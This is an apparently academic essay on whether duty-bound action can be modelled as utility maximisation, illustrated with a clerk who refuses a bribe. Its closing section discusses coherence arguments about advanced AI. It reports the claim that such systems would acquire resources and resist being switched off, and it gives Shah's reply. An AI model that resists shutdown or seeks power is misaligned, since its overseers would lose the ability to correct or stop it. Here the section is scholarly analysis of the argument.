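Bossert and Suzumura place almost no restriction on where the norm comes from, which is also the method's weakness. For any record of choices, we could invent a norm that forbids every option the person didn't choose. She would then have complied with it perfectly, and we could suppose she was indifferent among the remaining options. The test is informative only if we have some reason to attribute the norm to her apart from the choices we are trying to explain, for example because she told us about it or because everyone at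 the table follows it.

Another of Sen's examples, which they also discuss, shows why such evidence matters. A man accepts a distant acquaintance's invitation to tea, but stays at home if the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine. Like the polite guest, he changes his choice because of an option he had no intention of taking, though the extra option leads him to refuse where it led her to accept. His reason is not politeness but what he has learned about his host from the longer menu. If he had known about the cocaine beforehand, its appearance on the menu should make no difference to him. The guest learns nothing from seeing a single apple in the basket that would put her off it, unless she suspects that earlier guests left it because it was bruised, which letting her inspect the apple would settle.

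### Outcomes that include the act

Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, generalized the difference between the two descriptions. A "culmination outcome" is what a person ends up with, and a "comprehensive outcome" also covers how it came about, including who chose it. One of his examples is a garden party with one particularly comfortable chair. A guest would be delighted if the host told him to sit in it, but he won't rush to take it himself. He would end up in the chair either way, so the culmination outcome is the same, but the comprehensive outcomes differ because in one he has grabbed it.

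The clerk fails the consistency test on culmination outcomes, though she seemed to pass it easily. Suppose she refuses the bribe on Monday. On Tuesday, while her colleague is signing another false statement, her aunt offers her 1,000 as a birthday present, and she accepts it. On both days a false statement goes into the file whatever she does, and she can end up with or without the 1,000, so she has made opposite choices from the same menu. If we include her own act in the outcomes, "1,000 for signing a falsehood" and "1,000 from my aunt" are different, and she is consistent again.

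Mises's theory requires her to aim at a better state of affairs, which would have to be a comprehensive outcome, one that includes how it came about. Sen accepted that people maximise over such outcomes, so he didn't regard concern for how things come about as a departure from maximising. He also showed that an "as if" preference can yield the same choices as a rule that a person imposes on herself. But he thought it important to know whether she is following a rule or satisfying a taste, even when the mathematics is the same.

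Sen also relaxed the idea of maximising, because people often have to choose before they have made up their minds. In an old philosophical story, a donkey starves between two haystacks because it can't decide which is better. For Sen, eating from either would have been maximising, since neither was worse than the other. A clerk who can't say whether honesty matters more than her family's rent may likewise maximise by signing or by refusing. This leaves an observer with less to test, because either choice would be consistent with maximising.

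### Hausman's reply

The philosopher Daniel Hausman agreed with Sen that people act from duty against their own interests, but he denied that this means choosing against their preferences. Sen had called commitment "counterpreferential", which makes sense if preferring something means expecting to be better off with it. In a 2005 article and in *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012), Hausman argued that economists should use "preference" to mean a total comparative evaluation, which covers everything the person considers relevant to her choice. By this definition, the clerk prefers to refuse the money, because her preference takes both the money and her duty into account.

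Hausman saw a preference as a judgement that helps to explain choices, so he didn't return to Samuelson's view. He pointed out that choices also depend on beliefs. In his example, Romeo kills himself because he thinks Juliet is dead. Romeo could in fact have run away with her, but it would be absurd to conclude that he preferred death to a life with her. Similarly, a clerk who refuses to sign a true statement because she believes it is false hasn't revealed a preference against signing true statements.

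This gives Hausman a better answer to the charge of circularity than Mises had, since we can look for evidence of the clerk's judgement in what she believes, what she says and how she reasons. But he has to give up the hope that choices alone will reveal preferences. Because some preferences come from duty, he must also give up the assumption that satisfying people's preferences makes them better off, and he accepts that it often doesn't. Economists who want to measure welfare from choices would then have to ask why people prefer what they do, the sort of question Samuelson had hoped to avoid.

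Hausman's definition less clearly fits someone who never compares the options. A very honest clerk might hand back the statement without considering what she could do with 1,000. Hausman could say that she would rank refusing higher if asked, and this is probably true, but that ranking would be one we construct for her rather than the judgement that led her to refuse.

### Pettit's objection

In a 1985 essay, "Goals, Commitment, and Identity", Sen made the stronger claim that a person might choose against her own goals, not only against her own welfare. This claim is stronger because her goals may include other people's welfare or a cause, so she can act against her own welfare and still be pursuing her goals. He thought that she might limit that pursuit out of regard for other people's goals or for a rule. Peacock stresses in *Conclusion*, the closing chapter of a book on Sen, that Sen refuses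 to attribute to such a person an underlying goal that would explain her choices.

Sen had in mind cases like the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two colleagues can each do their share of a task or slack off. If both work, each gets 3, and if both slack, each gets 1. If only one works, he gets 0 and the slacker gets 4. Each does better by slacking, whatever the other does, so if both pursue their own payoff, they end up with 1 each. If both follow the rule "do your share", they get 3 each. Peacock describes Sen's point that such people satisfy their "true" preferences better by acting on a moral rule. On this view, they still want the highest payoff, but they don't choose by that preference alone.

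The philosopher Philip Pettit objected in the 2005 symposium to which Hausman also contributed. He accepted that commitment can change a person's goals, as when someone makes a friend's cause her own. But he did not accept that commitment could displace her goals altogether, so that she acted intentionally without pursuing any goal of hers. On the usual understanding, to act intentionally is to do what one believes will serve some goal one has. If the two colleagues do their share on purpose, doing their share is one of their goals, and the figures for their pay leave out part of what they care about.

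Sen replied with a story about an aeroplane. A passenger in a window seat is enjoying the sunshine when his neighbour asks him to lower the blind so he can see his computer game. The passenger thinks the game is silly and that his neighbour would do better to read a newspaper, but he lowers the blind. His goal isn't for his neighbour to play, and he may even wish his neighbour wouldn't. Sen thought the passenger was simply following a decent rule about letting other people do what they want.

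Pettit can say that following this rule is the passenger's goal. This answer works for the same reason as Smith's argument that anyone with a motive has a goal, and it has the same limitation. Pettit has to give up the idea that a goal is a result the person wants for its own sake and would welcome even if he didn't bring it about. If the blind had slipped down by accident, the passenger would have lost his sunshine and gained nothing he wanted.

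Sen's stronger claim is harder to defend, since he has to explain what makes the passenger act if none of the passenger's own goals does. He could say the passenger accepts a rule, but accepting a rule seems to involve wanting to keep it, at least in the thin sense in which the clerk wants not to sign. Pettit's objection does not refute Sen's weaker claim, that people restrict the pursuit of results by rules that are not themselves further results, and this claim is enough to describe both the passenger and the clerk. To keep it, Sen only has to stop insisting that the two have no goal in any sense.

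### What a test of choices can establish

The clerk fails the consistency test on one description of her options and passes it on another, so we can't tell from her choices whether she is goal-directed in the choice sense until we decide which description to use. In *Weighing Goods* (1991), John Broome proposed treating two outcomes as different only if it would be rational to prefer one to the other. Good manners give the guest a reason to distinguish the last apple from an apple with another beside it, but a cherry pie in the kitchen gives Morgenbesser no obvious reason to change his mind about blueberry. Broome's rule excludes the arbitrary redescriptions, but it relies on a judgement about what counts as a reason, so it supports Sen's point that consistency doesn't depend on choices alone.

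An observer who would rather not make that judgement can treat the description as a hypothesis and test it on new choices. If the guest wants to avoid depriving others of the last apple, she should also leave the last pear. She should take the last apple if the host says there is a full crate in the kitchen, and eat it happily if he puts it on her plate. If she does none of these things, an observer who offers a new description must admit that the original one was wrong.

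The same approach works for the clerk. If she ranks signing falsehoods below refusing, she will accept her aunt's money, sign true statements for a fee and refuse to sign false ones even when the bribe is disguised as a bonus. Her behavior could contradict any of these predictions. If she signed false statements for a bonus but not for cash in an envelope, we would have to conclude that she cares about something other than honesty, perhaps looking respectable.

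Even a perfect record would show only that some ranking fits her choices under that description, not that she had compared the options or chosen at all. A jammed rubber stamp, for example, leaves every statement unstamped whatever the alternatives, and its record satisfies contraction consistency as well as hers does.

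## Absolute duties in utility theory, 1954 to the present

A model of an absolute duty has to cover offers that nobody has made as well as those the clerk has refused. It also has to cover cases where she is unsure whether a statement is true. The clerk in the example has always known that the statement was false, but real clerks mostly sign things that are probably true. Models that give the same results when she is certain can give very different results when she isn't.

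### A penalty and its price

The simplest approach is to assign a negative utility to each false signature. Suppose that utility is −1,000,000 for her, and each unit of money has a utility of 1. The expected utility of an act is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If the chance that the statement is false is p, signing it for 1,000 has an expected utility of 1,000 − 1,000,000p, and refusing has an expected utility of zero. So she signs whenever p is below 0.001.

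She will now break the duty for a large enough offer, although her behavior looks like ordinary carefulness. If she knows that the statement is false, she refuses 1,000 and 6,000 but accepts 1,000,001. A larger penalty only raises the offer needed.

Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, recommends a model of this type. If knowing that an act is wrong gives someone a reason of weight W against it, then a probability p that it is wrong gives her a reason of weight p × W. She can still believe that justice and rights should yield only in extreme circumstances. Huemer doubts that any evidence favours an absolute duty over a very heavy one. For the clerk's working life he may be right, since nobody is going to offer her 1,000,001. But Weber's definition best fits a clerk who would never sign, and this one merely has a very high price. (Whether real people refuse all trade-offs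 is a matter for experiments.)

If breaking a duty carries an infinite penalty, no finite benefit can justify breaking it. But infinity multiplied by a positive probability, however small, is still infinite, so any act that might break the duty has an expected utility of minus infinity. Martin Smith's *How to Model Lexical Priority* (2025) describes a doctor who must treat a dying patient with one of three drugs, which carry a 20 per cent, a 1 per cent and a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of a fatal reaction. He should obviously choose the third. But if death has infinite disutility, all three drugs have the same expected utility, so the theory permits any of them.

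### Duty first, money second

In Turner's *Companion*, Elster proposed treating absolute duties as lexicographic preferences, which exclude any trade-off between the dominant value and other goods. He noted that without such preferences, economists who treat values as just another kind of preference may be unable to distinguish value-rational action from ordinary consumer choice.

We can write each of the clerk's options as a pair of numbers. The first is −1 if she signs a falsehood and 0 if she doesn't, and the second is the money she receives. She compares the first numbers and looks at the second only to break a tie. She therefore prefers refusing, (0, 0), to signing a falsehood for a billion, (−1, 1,000,000,000). She also prefers signing a true statement for a small fee, (0, 20), to refusing to sign it.

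John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who gave expected utility theory its axioms in the 1940s, ruled out such preferences with an axiom called continuity. Under this axiom, if a person prefers A to B and B to C, there is some probability p, strictly between 0 and 1, at which she is indifferent between B for certain and a gamble that gives her A with probability p and C with probability 1 − p. The traveller who valued Bangkok as much as a three-in-four chance of Cardiff had preferences that satisfied the axiom.

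For the clerk, let A be 1,000 and no false signature, B no money and no false signature, and C 1,000 and a false signature. The gamble is then an offer of 1,000 for signing a statement that is true with probability p. The clerk who assigns a false signature a penalty of 1,000,000 is indifferent when p is 0.999. The lexicographic clerk refuses at 0.999 and at 0.999999, and accepts only when p is exactly 1. She is not indifferent at any value of p, which violates the continuity axiom.

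Her ranking is still complete and transitive, so the violation doesn't make her muddled. In 1954, the mathematician Melvin Hausner worked out what remains of expected utility theory without continuity. Each of a person's utilities becomes a list of numbers. She takes the expectation of each entry and compares the resulting lists in dictionary order.

The best argument for continuity comes from everyday life. Many people say that no number of headaches could outweigh a human life. But Smith observes that they will drive to the pharmacy to buy painkillers for a friend, knowing there is a minute chance of killing someone on the way. Either they are behaving badly or their view about lives and headaches doesn't extend to every risk.

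### Rankings without a utility function

The economist Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 that a complete and transitive ranking of infinitely many options can lack a utility function. His example was a lexicographic ranking of pairs of numbers.

His result doesn't affect the clerk as long as she is always certain, because an ordinary utility function can then represent a duty that no sum of money outweighs. Her duty has only two values in that case, kept and broken, and a theorist can make the difference in utility between them larger than the utility of any sum. Let m units of money have a utility of m/(m + 1,000), so that 1,000 is worth half a unit of utility and no sum is worth a whole unit, and let a false signature subtract 1 from utility. Signing a falsehood for m then has a utility of m/(m + 1,000) − 1, which is below zero however large m is, while refusing has a utility of zero.

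Once statements can be more or less likely to be false, the duty has as many values as there are numbers between 0 and 1, so Debreu's argument applies.

1. Suppose that the lexicographic clerk has a utility function. Take any chance of signing a falsehood, and compare having that chance with no money and having it with 1 unit of money. She prefers the second, so there is a gap between the two utilities.
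2. The gaps for different chances never overlap, because she ranks every option with a smaller chance above every option with a larger one, whatever the money.
3. Each gap contains a fraction, meaning a ratio of two whole numbers. If we pick one from each gap, every chance has a fraction of its own.
4. But one can arrange all the fractions in a single endless list, and Georg Cantor proved that no list contains all the numbers between 0 and 1. There are too few fractions to go round, so she has no utility function.

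A theorist who still wants a utility function can keep the squeezed one and take its expectation. The clerk will then sign for 1,000 whenever the statement is more likely to be true than false. If a false signature subtracts 10 units of utility instead of 1, her choices under certainty stay the same, but she signs for 1,000 only if the chance of falsehood is below 5 per cent, and she refuses any sum once that chance reaches 10 per cent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes a version in which saving lives adds at most 100 and killing an innocent person subtracts 1,000, which also permits risks of up to 10 per cent.

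This is probably the best that a penalty can do. The clerk won't sign a statement she knows is false, whatever the benefit, and tiny risks don't paralyse her. But the ceiling has to apply to everything that might tempt her. If she would not sign even to save lives, the value of saving lives must have a ceiling too, so each further life adds less than the one before. It is hard to see why the thousandth person should matter less than the first.

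### Any sum for a smaller risk

Suppose the law requires the clerk to certify a figure today, and she can't avoid this by resigning. Based on her records, there is a 0.10 per cent chance that the figure is false. An accountant could reduce that chance to 0.09 per cent.

With a penalty of 1,000,000, reducing the risk from 0.0010 to 0.0009 is worth 0.0001 × 1,000,000, so the clerk will pay the accountant up to 100. With an infinite penalty, she has no reason to prefer either risk. The lexicographic clerk ranks −0.0009 above −0.0010 and pays whatever the accountant asks, even if she has to sell her house. She would then borrow money to reduce the risk to 0.0008. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this implausibly fanatical. In the more usual case, where she is free to decline, she never signs anything, because no statement is absolutely certain.

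Lexicographic utility is an odd model of value-rationality. Weber's dutiful person acts regardless of the result, but the lexicographic clerk ranks one result, a low chance of having signed a falsehood, above all others. She is goal-directed in the outcome sense, because she changes what she does whenever that would lower the chance by even a hundredth of a per cent.

The problem gets worse if the first number counts the clerk's false signatures, because she will then sign one falsehood today to avoid signing five next year. In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney treats refusing such trades as characteristic of deontology, the family of moral theories that forbid some kinds of act even when committing one would prevent several more. The clerk would at least turn down the employer who offered to hire an auditor, since the first number counts only her own signatures. A theorist could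 also block the trade between the clerk's own signatures by ranking whole histories more elaborately.

### Striking out the forbidden act

If the duty is instead a constraint, the clerk strikes signing a falsehood off her list and picks the best of what remains. She never compares the forbidden act with anything, so it needs no number. When she is certain of the facts and has a permitted option, her choices match the lexicographic clerk's. If every option breaks a duty, she has nothing left to choose, whereas the lexicographic clerk can still pick the least bad option.

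Huemer considers which acts an agent with an absolute duty should rule out when she isn't certain whether they would break it. If she rules out every act that might break the duty, she can do almost nothing. If she rules out only acts that are certain to break it, the duty almost never applies, because almost nothing is certain. The remaining option is to set a threshold. For example, she might sign a statement only if she is at least 95 per cent sure that it is true.

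| | Statement certainly false | 4 per cent chance that it is false, offer of 1,000 | Cutting an unavoidable risk from 0.10 to 0.09 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 1,000,000 | Signs for more than 1,000,000 | Refuses | Pays up to 100 |
| Lexicographic preference | Never signs | Refuses | Pays any sum |
| Constraint with a 95 per cent threshold | Never signs | Signs | Pays nothing |

The threshold clerk seems the most sensible of the three, but Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, found a serious problem with her rule. (Smith is Michael Smith, who argued that every motive includes a goal.) In their example, two skiers are heading down a mountain on different paths, and each will set off an avalanche that kills ten people unless you shoot him. You ought to shoot a skier who is doing it deliberately but must never shoot one who doesn't know of the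 danger, and you can't be sure which kind each skier is.

Suppose you are 96 per cent sure of each skier's guilt and the threshold for shooting is 95 per cent. Each shot is permissible when judged alone. But if the two probabilities are independent, the chance that both skiers are guilty is 0.96 × 0.96, or 92.16 per cent, which is below the threshold, so shooting both is impermissible.

The same problem arises for the clerk. She has two unrelated statements, each 96 per cent likely to be true, and may sign either because each is above the 95 per cent threshold. If she considers them together, she may not sign both, because the chance that both are true is only about 92 per cent. A rule that she always consider them separately wouldn't help if someone stapled the pages together and asked for a single signature, since she would then have only one act to consider, and it would fall below the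 threshold. Stapling the pages shouldn't make that much difference to what honesty requires. Even if each statement is 99.9 per cent likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true falls below 95 per cent at the fifty-second statement.

Huemer called the principle at stake "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong". If it is appropriate to do A whether or not one does B, and appropriate to do B whether or not one does A, then it is appropriate to do both. The "whether or not" clauses exclude cases where one act is appropriate only without the other. For example, if cutting either of two wires would defuse a bomb but cutting both would set it off, a bomb disposal expert may cut one only if she leaves the other alone. The two statements don't interact in this way.

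### Replies to the problem of two acts

One reply is that they do interact, because signing the first uses up some of the risk the clerk may take. Huemer objects that this gives absurd results for criminal trials, since the amount of proof a jury needed would depend on how many people its members had convicted in earlier trials. Likewise, a clerk near the end of a busy year would have to turn away a well-documented statement that a new colleague could sign.

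Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch proposed in 2008 that the threshold should apply to each possible victim separately. Under this rule you may shoot both skiers, since neither one's risk of being wronged exceeds the threshold. Huemer tests the rule by imagining a soldier in a just war, with the threshold set at 10 per cent. The soldier can end the war by shooting the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1 per cent chance of being an innocent civilian, or by letting a computer choose one of ten cities at random and destroy it, which will certainly kill a million innocent people. Each inhabitant of the ten cities runs a risk of only 10 per cent, so the rule forbids shooting the brother and permits destroying the city. This seems to me a decisive objection to the rule as it stands, whatever the threshold.

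Tarsney suggests that duties apply to single choices, so a combination of permissible choices is also permissible. Someone who can shoot the skiers separately still makes two choices if he kills both with one bullet, and the clerk with the stapled pages still makes two if she could take them apart. But if she can only sign both or neither, she has one choice and must refuse. So whether she may sign both depends on whether she could have signed just one. Tarsney admits that this is counterintuitive but thinks believers in absolute duties may have to accept it.

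He also uses stochastic dominance to answer the complaint that any threshold is arbitrary. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every given level of outcome, and more likely to reach some level. The clerk's possible outcomes can be ranked from worst to best as signing a falsehood, refusing to sign a true statement, signing a true statement for 1,000, and refusing to sign a falsehood. If the statement is at least 50 per cent likely to be false, refusing dominates signing. If the chance is 49 per cent, signing is more likely than refusing to lead to an outcome at least as good as signing a true statement for 1,000, and neither option dominates.

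The figure of 50 per cent therefore follows from the order of the outcomes, so no one has to choose a penalty. But it depends on the assumption that keeping an absolute duty is better than any honest gain. It is also very lenient, since a judge could convict a defendant who had a 49 per cent chance of being innocent. Tarsney offers it only as a minimum, which other principles may add to.

In *Deontological decision theory*, Barrington (2022) proposes Filtered Maximization, which combines a constraint with expected values. Each outcome has a "duty value". The agent first discards acts whose expected duty value is below a floor, then chooses the remaining act with the highest expected value. If a false signature has a duty value of −1 and the floor is −0.05, the clerk may sign a statement that is 96 per cent likely to be true. The expected duty value of signing is −0.04, which is already above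 the floor, so she doesn't pay to reduce the risk further. If a graver falsehood has a duty value of −10, the same floor permits a risk of at most 0.5 per cent. The stapled pages are still a problem if the floor is fixed, because their expected duty values add up to −0.08, which is below it.

Smith goes back to lexicographic utilities and makes them less fanatical. Developing an idea of Chad Lee-Stronach's, he lets people ignore risks below a certain size, which he calls de minimis, so the pharmacy trip is no longer a problem. But if "small" means improbable, ignoring small risks is dangerous. If a statement could be false in a thousand separate ways, each with a probability of 0.05 per cent, a clerk who ignored each of them would ignore an even chance of signing a falsehood.

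Smith therefore proposes judging whether a risk is de minimis, or small enough to ignore, by how abnormal the event would be, meaning how much it would need explaining. Suppose one of a thousand lottery tickets has won. A clerk might say that ticket 417 lost because she knows the odds, or because she has read the official results, which contain a misprint one time in a thousand. Her statement is equally likely to be true in both cases. But if ticket 417 turned out to have won, there would be a misprint to explain in the second case and nothing to explain in the first. On this view, she may ignore the risk that the ticket won only if she has read the results.

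This matches how people think about evidence, and it helps with the stapled pages. If an error in each page would be abnormal, so would an error in at least one of them, so abnormal risks don't add up the way probabilities do. The disadvantage is that they don't add up over a career either. A clerk who signs a million well-documented statements will almost certainly sign some false ones, and on this view she could apparently ignore the risk throughout.

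Some of these difficulties may come from misdescribing the duty. Lazar's *Duty and Doubt* argues that the basic ideas of decision theory needn't put deontologists off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a reason for doubt, that standard theory assigns a utility to each outcome regardless of how likely it was. A clerk who signs without reading, and happens to sign something true, gets the same utility as one who checked. Many people would say the first clerk still acted dishonestly. If her duty is to sign only what she has good reason to believe, she can usually tell whether she is keeping it, though she still has to decide how good a reason must be. Two well-supported pages also remain well supported when stapled together.

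### Formal agents with separate obligations

Engineers have built constraints into mathematical models of decision-making. In a Markov decision process, an agent moves from state to state, chooses an action in each, and collects rewards. What happens next depends only on the present state and action. The designer looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward. A constrained Markov decision process, the subject of a 1999 book by Eitan Altman, adds a separate count of costs and a limit d on their expected total:

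maximise E[total reward] subject to E[total cost] ≤ d

For the clerk, the reward is money and each false signature has a cost of 1. If d, the limit on expected cost, is zero, she signs nothing that could be false. If d is 0.05, and her only decision is whether to sign a certain falsehood for 1,000, the best policy is to roll a twenty-sided die and sign if it shows a one. Her expected gain is 50 and her expected cost is 0.05, which is within the limit, but nobody would call her honest. To model an absolute duty, the designer has to forbid the act in every state where the clerk knows that the statement is false, rather than limit how often she commits it on average.

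Even a limit on the average differs from a fixed penalty, because its implicit price changes with the offer. If the man offers 1,000, raising the limit d by 0.01 would earn her another 10, which is a price of 1,000 per false signature. If he offers 6,000, the price is 6,000. The price measures what she could have earned by signing, not how much she cares.

Logicians who model agents separate duties from wants more thoroughly. An influential design from the early 1990s gave agents beliefs, desires and intentions. In 2002, Jan Broersen and colleagues added obligations in a system called BOID. *The Rationale behind the Concept of Goal* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2015) uses one set of rules for what an agent believes, another for what she is obliged to do, and a third for the outcomes she finds acceptable, listed from best to worst.

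Their example is Alice, whose first choice on Saturdays is to visit John, followed by visiting her parents, then watching a film at home. If she believes that John is away, she plans to visit her parents. She also visits her parents if John is at home but serving a sentence that allows no visitors. In that case, visiting John is possible and remains her first choice, but an obligation not to visit him rules it out. Governatori and colleagues call the remaining intention a "social intention", meaning one that violates no norm.

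The clerk fits this scheme well. Her list of acceptable outcomes puts the 1,000 above going home without it, and her obligation not to sign falsehoods removes the first option. A single utility function would merge her preference with her obligation. Keeping them separate lets us say that she wants the money and refuses it, which preserves Sen's distinction between satisfying a taste and following a rule. An obligation rule can also specify what to do after a violation, as when a driver who causes damage must pay compensation, so it gives guidance in some cases where a simple constraint would leave no permitted option.

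But these rules don't show why she obeys. Governatori and colleagues mention that one reason to respect norms is that other agents may punish violations, so the same obligation rule could describe a clerk who fears the auditors. Weber would have called that clerk instrumentally rational. The rules also contain no probabilities, so the clerk must conclude that the statement is false before she can apply her rule.

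Of these models, the constraint comes closest to Weber's "regardless of consequences". The clerk with a finite penalty considers the consequences and usually finds them too small to matter, and the lexicographic clerk cares about one consequence above everything else. Only the clerk who removes the act from her options leaves its consequences out of the comparison. But she needs a way to decide when the rule applies, and the thresholds that philosophers have proposed are either arbitrary or sensitive to how she divides up her acts. She has the same problem under Weber's definition, because a person who disregards the consequences of signing must still find out whether the statement is true. She could always check again, and to decide when to stop she will probably weigh the time and effort of another check against the risk of a mistake.

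## Rewriting duties as rankings of outcomes, 1982 to the present

A constraint requires the clerk to ignore the consequences of signing when she compares her options. A theorist may be able to reach the same verdicts without a constraint by ranking outcomes suitably and telling her to bring about the best one she can. Philosophers call this consequentializing. If it works for every duty, Mises seems to have been right that the dutiful person pursues an end as everyone else does, and Weber's distinction starts to look like a choice of notation.

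### One ranking for everybody

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick distinguished two ways of caring about rights. A person may try to minimize the total number of violations, or she may treat rights as "side constraints", which she must not violate even to prevent five violations by other people. Suppose the clerk can stop five colleagues from signing one falsehood each, but only by signing one herself. Under a side constraint against signing falsehoods, she refuses, and the files end up with five false signatures instead of one.

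No ranking of outcomes that everyone shares can give this verdict to every clerk.

1. Suppose the clerk can stop her colleague from signing a falsehood only by signing one herself. If she must not sign to prevent five false signatures, she must not sign to prevent one. So the ranking has to put "only the colleague signs" above "only the clerk signs".
2. Now suppose the colleague can stop the clerk only by signing. The same constraint applies to him, so the ranking has to put "only the clerk signs" above "only the colleague signs".
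3. No ranking can do both.

A theorist could try to separate the two cases by motive, by counting a signature as especially bad if someone gives it to prevent other signatures. Refusing is then best in both cases. But the problem returns if five colleagues are each about to give a signature of this especially bad kind, and the clerk can stop them by giving one herself. Signing is now better on the shared ranking, because five such signatures are worse than one.

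### A ranking for each person and moment

In "Rights and Agency" (1982), Sen allowed the ranking to depend on who is evaluating. From the clerk's position, an outcome in which she signs a falsehood is worse than one in which five other people do. From her colleague's position, the outcomes in which he signs are the worst. By not signing, each can then bring about the available outcome that he or she ranks highest.

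This doesn't cover cases where the clerk would be preventing her own later signatures. Suppose she knows that she will sign five falsehoods for bribes on Friday unless she signs one on Monday and earns a transfer to an office where nobody offers bribes. A constraint still forbids Monday's signature. James Dreier's "Structures of Normative Theories" (1993) dealt with such cases by making the ranking relative to times as well as people. On Monday, the worst outcomes are those in which she signs a falsehood that day.

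Her ranking then changes during the week. By Friday, she ranks the outcomes in which she signs on Friday lowest, so what she chose on Monday is now below what she rejected. This is awkward because her honesty is supposed to be constant, and the constraint itself ("don't sign falsehoods now") never changes.

Douglas Portmore gave a general recipe in "Consequentializing Moral Theories" (2007). It takes whatever a moral theory treats as relevant to whether an act is right and makes it relevant to how outcomes rank. Portmore wanted to keep the idea, which many people find compelling, that it can't be wrong to bring about the best available outcome. His recipe does this while avoiding the repugnant conclusions that older versions of consequentialism drew from that idea, such as that the clerk should sign.

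Nozick anticipated this approach in a 1974 footnote. He described a person whose goal gives infinite negative weight to *her own* violations of a constraint, and he called such ways of turning a constraint into a goal "gimmicky". The philosopher Mark Schroeder objected in 2007 that the ordinary word "good" doesn't work like this. When people disagree about whether an outcome is good, they don't settle the matter by saying that it is good relative to a particular person at a particular time.

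This objection weakens Portmore's reason for using the recipe more than it weakens the recipe itself. It is hard to criticise someone for making the world better, but much easier to criticise her for making it better relative to her on Monday, unless we already accept that she must not sign. The ranking gives the right verdict because the theorist used the duty to draw it up.

### Theories that resist, and theories that differ in their reasons

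In "Consequentialize This" (2011), Campbell Brown denied that every moral theory can be consequentialized. If every theory could be, he pointed out, consequentialism would have no content. He divided consequentialism into three conditions and described theories that violate each one.

The condition he called agent neutrality requires one ranking for everyone, which rules out Nozick's constraint. Another condition is that there are no moral dilemmas. Suppose the clerk has sworn to certify every figure by noon and never to certify a figure she hasn't checked, and a figure arrives too late for her to check it by noon. Some theories hold that whatever she does is wrong. No ranking can reproduce that verdict, because one of her two options must rank at least as high as the other, and a consequentialist permits her to take it. The last condition, dominance, requires roughly that the verdicts in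 different situations fit together well enough to come from a single ranking.

A theorist who gives each person a separate ranking of outcomes at each moment avoids the requirement of neutrality. If the ranking may also vary with the situation, the theory's verdicts no longer need to be consistent across situations, and only theories that allow moral dilemmas are excluded. But such a ranking is little more than a list of the theory's verdicts in another notation.

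Franz Dietrich and Christian List argued in "What Matters and How It Matters" (2017) that two theories can agree about every possible case and still be different theories. In their framework, a theory specifies which properties of the options matter in a given context and how to rank the resulting bundles of properties. Together these determine what a person may do, but one can't infer them from what a person may do, because different properties and rankings can produce the same permissions. Dietrich and List compared this with science, where two theories can make the same predictions and give different explanations.

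The honest clerk may refuse to sign because signing would deceive the readers. A consequentialized clerk refuses because she ranks last any outcome that contains a false signature of hers. The two always sign the same documents, but they can give different reasons to a colleague who asks why he should refuse too. The honest clerk can point to the readers, who are as much his concern as hers, while the other can only mention her own record. Mises would have said that the second clerk's end was to avoid signing falsely, and an observer who knew only her choices couldn't prove him wrong.

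### One point for every permitted history

Researchers who study artificial agents use a construction that requires no moral theory. It starts with a policy and the histories (sequences of observations and acts) that the policy can produce.

U(history) = 1 if the policy can produce that history, and 0 if it can't

An agent that follows the policy gets a utility of 1 whatever it observes, and no agent can get more than 1. So the policy maximises expected utility under every assignment of probabilities to the observations.

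Suppose the clerk receives two statements, each true or false, and can sign or refuse each one. Each statement allows four combinations of truth value and act, so there are sixteen possible histories. A policy of signing true statements and refusing false ones can produce only four of them, one for each way the two statements might turn out. These four histories get a utility of 1, and the other twelve get 0. If truth and falsehood are equally likely, a clerk who signs everything has an expected utility of a quarter, since she gets 1 only when both statements are true. With twenty statements there are about 1.1 trillion histories, and about a million of them get 1.

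The same method works for the clerk who signs everything. If we give 1 only to the histories that contain nothing but signatures, she becomes the maximiser and the honest clerk falls short. It also works for a device that twitches after every observation, because we can give 1 to the history in which it always twitches. If the device twitches at random, it might produce any history, so we have to either give 1 to all of them or wait until it has finished and give 1 to the one it produced.

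A variant of the construction gives one point for every step at which the agent does what its policy prescribes. This can fail if the agent's acts affect how many steps there are. Suppose the third of the twenty statements is false, the rest are true, and the office will dismiss the clerk if she refuses to sign. She gets a total of three points if she refuses, but nineteen if she signs the falsehood and follows her policy afterwards. The all-or-nothing function avoids this problem because a single false signature makes the whole history worth 0. For the same reason, it rules out the trade made by the lexicographic clerk, who would sign one falsehood today to avoid signing five next year.

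### What the coherence theorems imply

The construction became important in a debate about advanced AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that sufficiently optimised agents will appear coherent. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A can be led to pay for three swaps that leave it with what it had at the start. If people could spot such a weakness in a system much more intelligent than they are, the system could presumably spot it too and correct it. We should therefore expect the system to look to us like a maximiser of expected utility. Many people inferred that it would be goal-directed, meaning that it would do whatever made certain outcomes more likely, including acquiring resources and resisting attempts to switch it off.

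Rohin Shah objected to the last inference in an essay of 2018, "Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior". A reply to him, *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, puts his argument in three lines:

1. Any behaviour whatsoever maximises some utility function.
2. Not all behaviours are goal-directed.
3. So the fact that a system's behaviour maximises some utility function doesn't imply that the behaviour is goal-directed.

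The twitching device supplies the second premise. Nobody can exploit it, because it never trades anything. It could contain an excellent model of the world, as long as the model has no influence on the twitching. But it doesn't guard its power supply. If it breaks down, its policy can produce the history in which it breaks down at that moment, so the breakdown is no loss to it. A device that tried to twitch *as often as possible* would have a reason to protect itself, and perhaps to find a second source of power, although the two devices might behave identically until someone tried to unplug them.

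Shah claimed only that the theorems don't show that AI systems will have goals. He thought that people would probably build systems with goals, and that a system with an explicitly represented utility function would usually behave as if it had a goal, since a function that someone can write down is likely to be fairly simple. *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), an early response, says that he is broadly correct but that the issue is more complex than he suggested.

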